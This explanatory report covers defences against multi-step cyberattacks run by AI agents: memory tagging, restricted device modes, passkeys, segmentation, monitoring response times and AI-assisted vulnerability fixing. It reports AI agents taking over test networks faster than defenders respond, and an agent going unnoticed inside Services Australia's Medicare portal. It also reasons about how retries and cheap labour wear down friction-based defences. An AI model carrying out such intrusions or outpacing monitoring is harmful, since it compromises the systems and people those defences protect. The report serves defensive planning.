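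Google achieved most of this by writing new code in safer languages, not by replacing the old code. Other programs can do the same, but the old code remains, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw at a boundary. Memory-safe code also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic or stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

Hardware defences such as pointer authentication and memory tagging can make the remaining flaws harder to use. Memory tagging labels blocks of memory and stops a program when it uses an address with the wrong label. Apple built a version called Memory Integrity Enforcement into the iPhones it released in September 2025. Apple's researchers tried to adapt exploit chains from earlier attacks to the new phones and reported that they couldn't rebuild any of them.

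A single protection broke every old chain tested, which is a strong result. But Apple was testing its own product, and a group designing a new chain would choose flaws that work on the new hardware. Pointer authentication hadn't stopped Coruna's developers, though it had given them another link to build and maintain.

### Restricted device modes

Apple's Lockdown Mode and Android's Advanced Protection are settings for people who expect sophisticated attacks. They turn off or restrict features that attackers often use. Lockdown Mode, for instance, blocks most types of message attachment and disables some web technologies. An attacker can't start a chain whose first link needs one of those features.

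Evidence from real attacks is encouraging but thin. In April 2023 Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode had warned some targets of attempted attacks with one of NSO's chains, and that Citizen Lab had not seen that chain succeed on any phone with the mode on. Google's researchers found that the Coruna exploit kit checks for Lockdown Mode and stops if it is on. Its developers may have known that their exploits would fail, or wanted to avoid users who were likely to notice and report an attack, but in either case the mode protected users from the kit.

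Few people turn these modes on, because they make some websites and messages work badly. An attacker who wants as many phones as possible can skip the protected ones. This protects their owners but barely reduces the total damage. The modes matter more against a surveillance company whose customer wants one particular person's phone. They would also matter more if vendors could make some restrictions standard.

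### Authentication and network segmentation

Strong authentication makes a stolen password useless on its own. In 2019 Google and two American universities measured how often different second checks at login had blocked attempts to take over Google accounts:

| Second check | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
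| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are some of the few published figures that come close to a per-step success rate. Text-message codes let through 4% of mass phishing and 24% of targeted attacks. If AI lets criminals target ordinary victims as individually as they used to target valuable ones, the success rate against text-message codes could rise sixfold without anyone discovering a new flaw, while the rate against security keys would stay near zero.

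A security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or computer, works only with the genuine website, so the user can't hand the secret to an impostor. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and other multi-factor authentication elsewhere, especially for administrators and remote access. An attacker who already controls a user's computer may still be able to act as that user after the login, so passkeys are better at preventing initial access than at stopping later steps in the chain.

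Segmentation is meant to limit what an attacker can reach after breaking in, but its effect is much harder to measure. Two models took over Zero Energy's research systems despite the separate domains and, as Zorz reports, signed or encrypted internal traffic. That is discouraging, but the router error had undone part of the segmentation, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. So the result doesn't show how well segmentation or Credential Guard works when an organisation sets it up correctly.

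Testers could measure how well a defence breaks chains by running the same agent on a cyber range with and without it, and counting the successes. If a defence lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate from nearly 100% to 70%, the chance of it still succeeding in all 12 of 12 runs would be about 1%. Twelve runs at the model's median cost would come to only about $2,000. Repeating the test on several networks would be better, because a segment boundary that stops an agent on one network may not be on its route through another.

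*WHEN AI SAFETY BECOMES A COMPETITIVE MOAT* argues for controls that break a chain even if the exploits are public. Its examples are hardware-backed logins, allowing only approved programs to run, and blocking outgoing connections by default. In the Target breach, attackers installed their own programs on payment terminals and sent the card data to outside servers. Either of the last two controls might have stopped them at a late step, however they had got in.

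### Monitoring with response

Monitoring can end an attack at any step if the response is fast enough. According to Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy was 15.4 hours.

As an illustration, suppose defenders get one alert at a random moment during an attack that takes the median time on Zero Energy. Their chance of shutting it down in time depends on how quickly they respond:

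| Time from alert to shutdown | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 48% | 81% |
| 24 hours | 0% | 44% |

A team that needs a day to respond could stop the older model nearly half the time but never the newer one. An organisation that works only in office hours may therefore benefit more from having someone on call at night, or from software that can isolate a machine automatically, than from a more sensitive detector.

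The NCSC thinks attacks by current models would probably be detectable. The reported intrusions only partly support this, since nobody at Services Australia noticed the agent in its Medicare portal. OpenAI did have an early alert before the Hugging Face breach, but its response was weak.

### Tedious defences and hard barriers

In Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues distinguished defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. They expected the first kind to become considerably weaker, because models run at scale can get through tedious work quickly.

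SaferAI's ransomware figures show how this could happen. With a success rate of 6.4% and average ransom income of $165,000 per success, one attempt earns the gang about $10,600 on average. If a defence adds 120 hours of skilled work and an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the extra work costs $12,000 and the attack no longer pays. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, about $11 an hour, the same work would cost around $1,300, which is too little to deter the gang.

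Retries have a similar effect. If a defence lets through 1% of tries, a person may give up after a few dozen, but an agent that makes 300 independent tries has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Retries don't weaken a security key, because trying a stolen password 300 times doesn't produce the key.

Wolf Solutions, a personal blog, goes further, arguing that friction stops working altogether once an attempt costs almost nothing and the model reasons like an expert. There are several reasons to doubt this.

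Extra work raises an agent's costs and gives it more chances to fail. A defence that doubles the length of a task lowers a 50% success rate to 25% under the half-life model, and to about a third under the other fitted curves. Tedious work also takes time and creates more activity for defenders to detect. An agent that can make enough tries, each with a 1% chance of success, is nearly certain to get through. If defenders notice each try with probability 2% and shut the attack down, that chance falls to about 33%. On the AgentCyberRange networks, agents often set off decoys, which are only a nuisance to a careful attacker. So friction may keep much of its value if someone responds to alerts, and lose most of it otherwise.

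Hard barriers aren't safe from AI either. Carlini and colleagues count randomising the kernel's position in memory as one, yet Trident got past it in 2016 with one extra vulnerability. "Hard" seems to mean that an attacker needs another flaw to get through, not just more labour. That requirement still matters a lot, but AI has become good at finding flaws. One of the chains that Anthropic described in October crossed Chrome's sandbox, which most people would call a hard barrier.

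Whether a defence is a hard barrier or merely tedious depends on the attacker, so it is more useful to ask this about each defence than to classify them all in advance. A text-message code stops a program that only guesses passwords, but merely inconveniences a patient impostor. No published experiment appears to test the same agent against both a tedious defence and a hard one on the same target, so the size of the difference is still a matter of judgement.

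### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can also use AI to remove links before attackers find them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this purpose. Cloudflare, for example, ran it on more than 50 of its own code repositories, according to Botcrawl.

Some large projects are now fixing far more flaws. Mozilla fixed about 20 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 400 in April, and it credited Claude with about two-thirds of the findings (ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale*). The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel project gives a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect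 security, so many of those were probably useless to an attacker.

Smaller projects have had trouble keeping up. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic, so the final share should be much higher. But people have to check each of the thousands of issues the model has flagged, write fixes that don't break anything, and get users to install them.

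NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes the backlog to technical debt, the problems that build up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe hopes that each security engineer might eventually direct a hundred agents that find and fix bugs, which would finally give defenders the advantage. Saxe thinks this will take an enormous amount of innovation.

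The first fixes at a boundary may achieve little. In the earlier example of 13 sandbox escapes, the attacker's chance of getting through falls from 95% to 79% after six fixes, and is still 49% after ten. Most of the benefit comes once defenders have fixed nearly every flaw an attacker could find. A fall in the number of new flaws found by equally thorough searches would be a better sign of success than the number of fixes.

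PentesterLab (2026) is more optimistic about steady small repairs. It argues that an attacker has to get every link right and keep it working across versions, while a defender can rewrite fragile code without proving that anyone could exploit it. If routine changes have a 10% chance each month of breaking any given link, a single exploit has a 53% chance of surviving six months, but a chain of five has only a 4% chance. An attacker with spare exploits would do better, and one with an AI agent could replace broken links faster, so the advantage depends on whether defenders change code faster than attackers can repair their chains.

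Defenders can use agents for more than repairs. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. But NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose when an agent makes a mistake. A hospital whose agent wrongly isolates a server may have to cancel operations, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a server has lost only one attempt. A company could therefore let an agent disconnect a single laptop without asking, but require a person's approval before it shuts down anything many people depend on.
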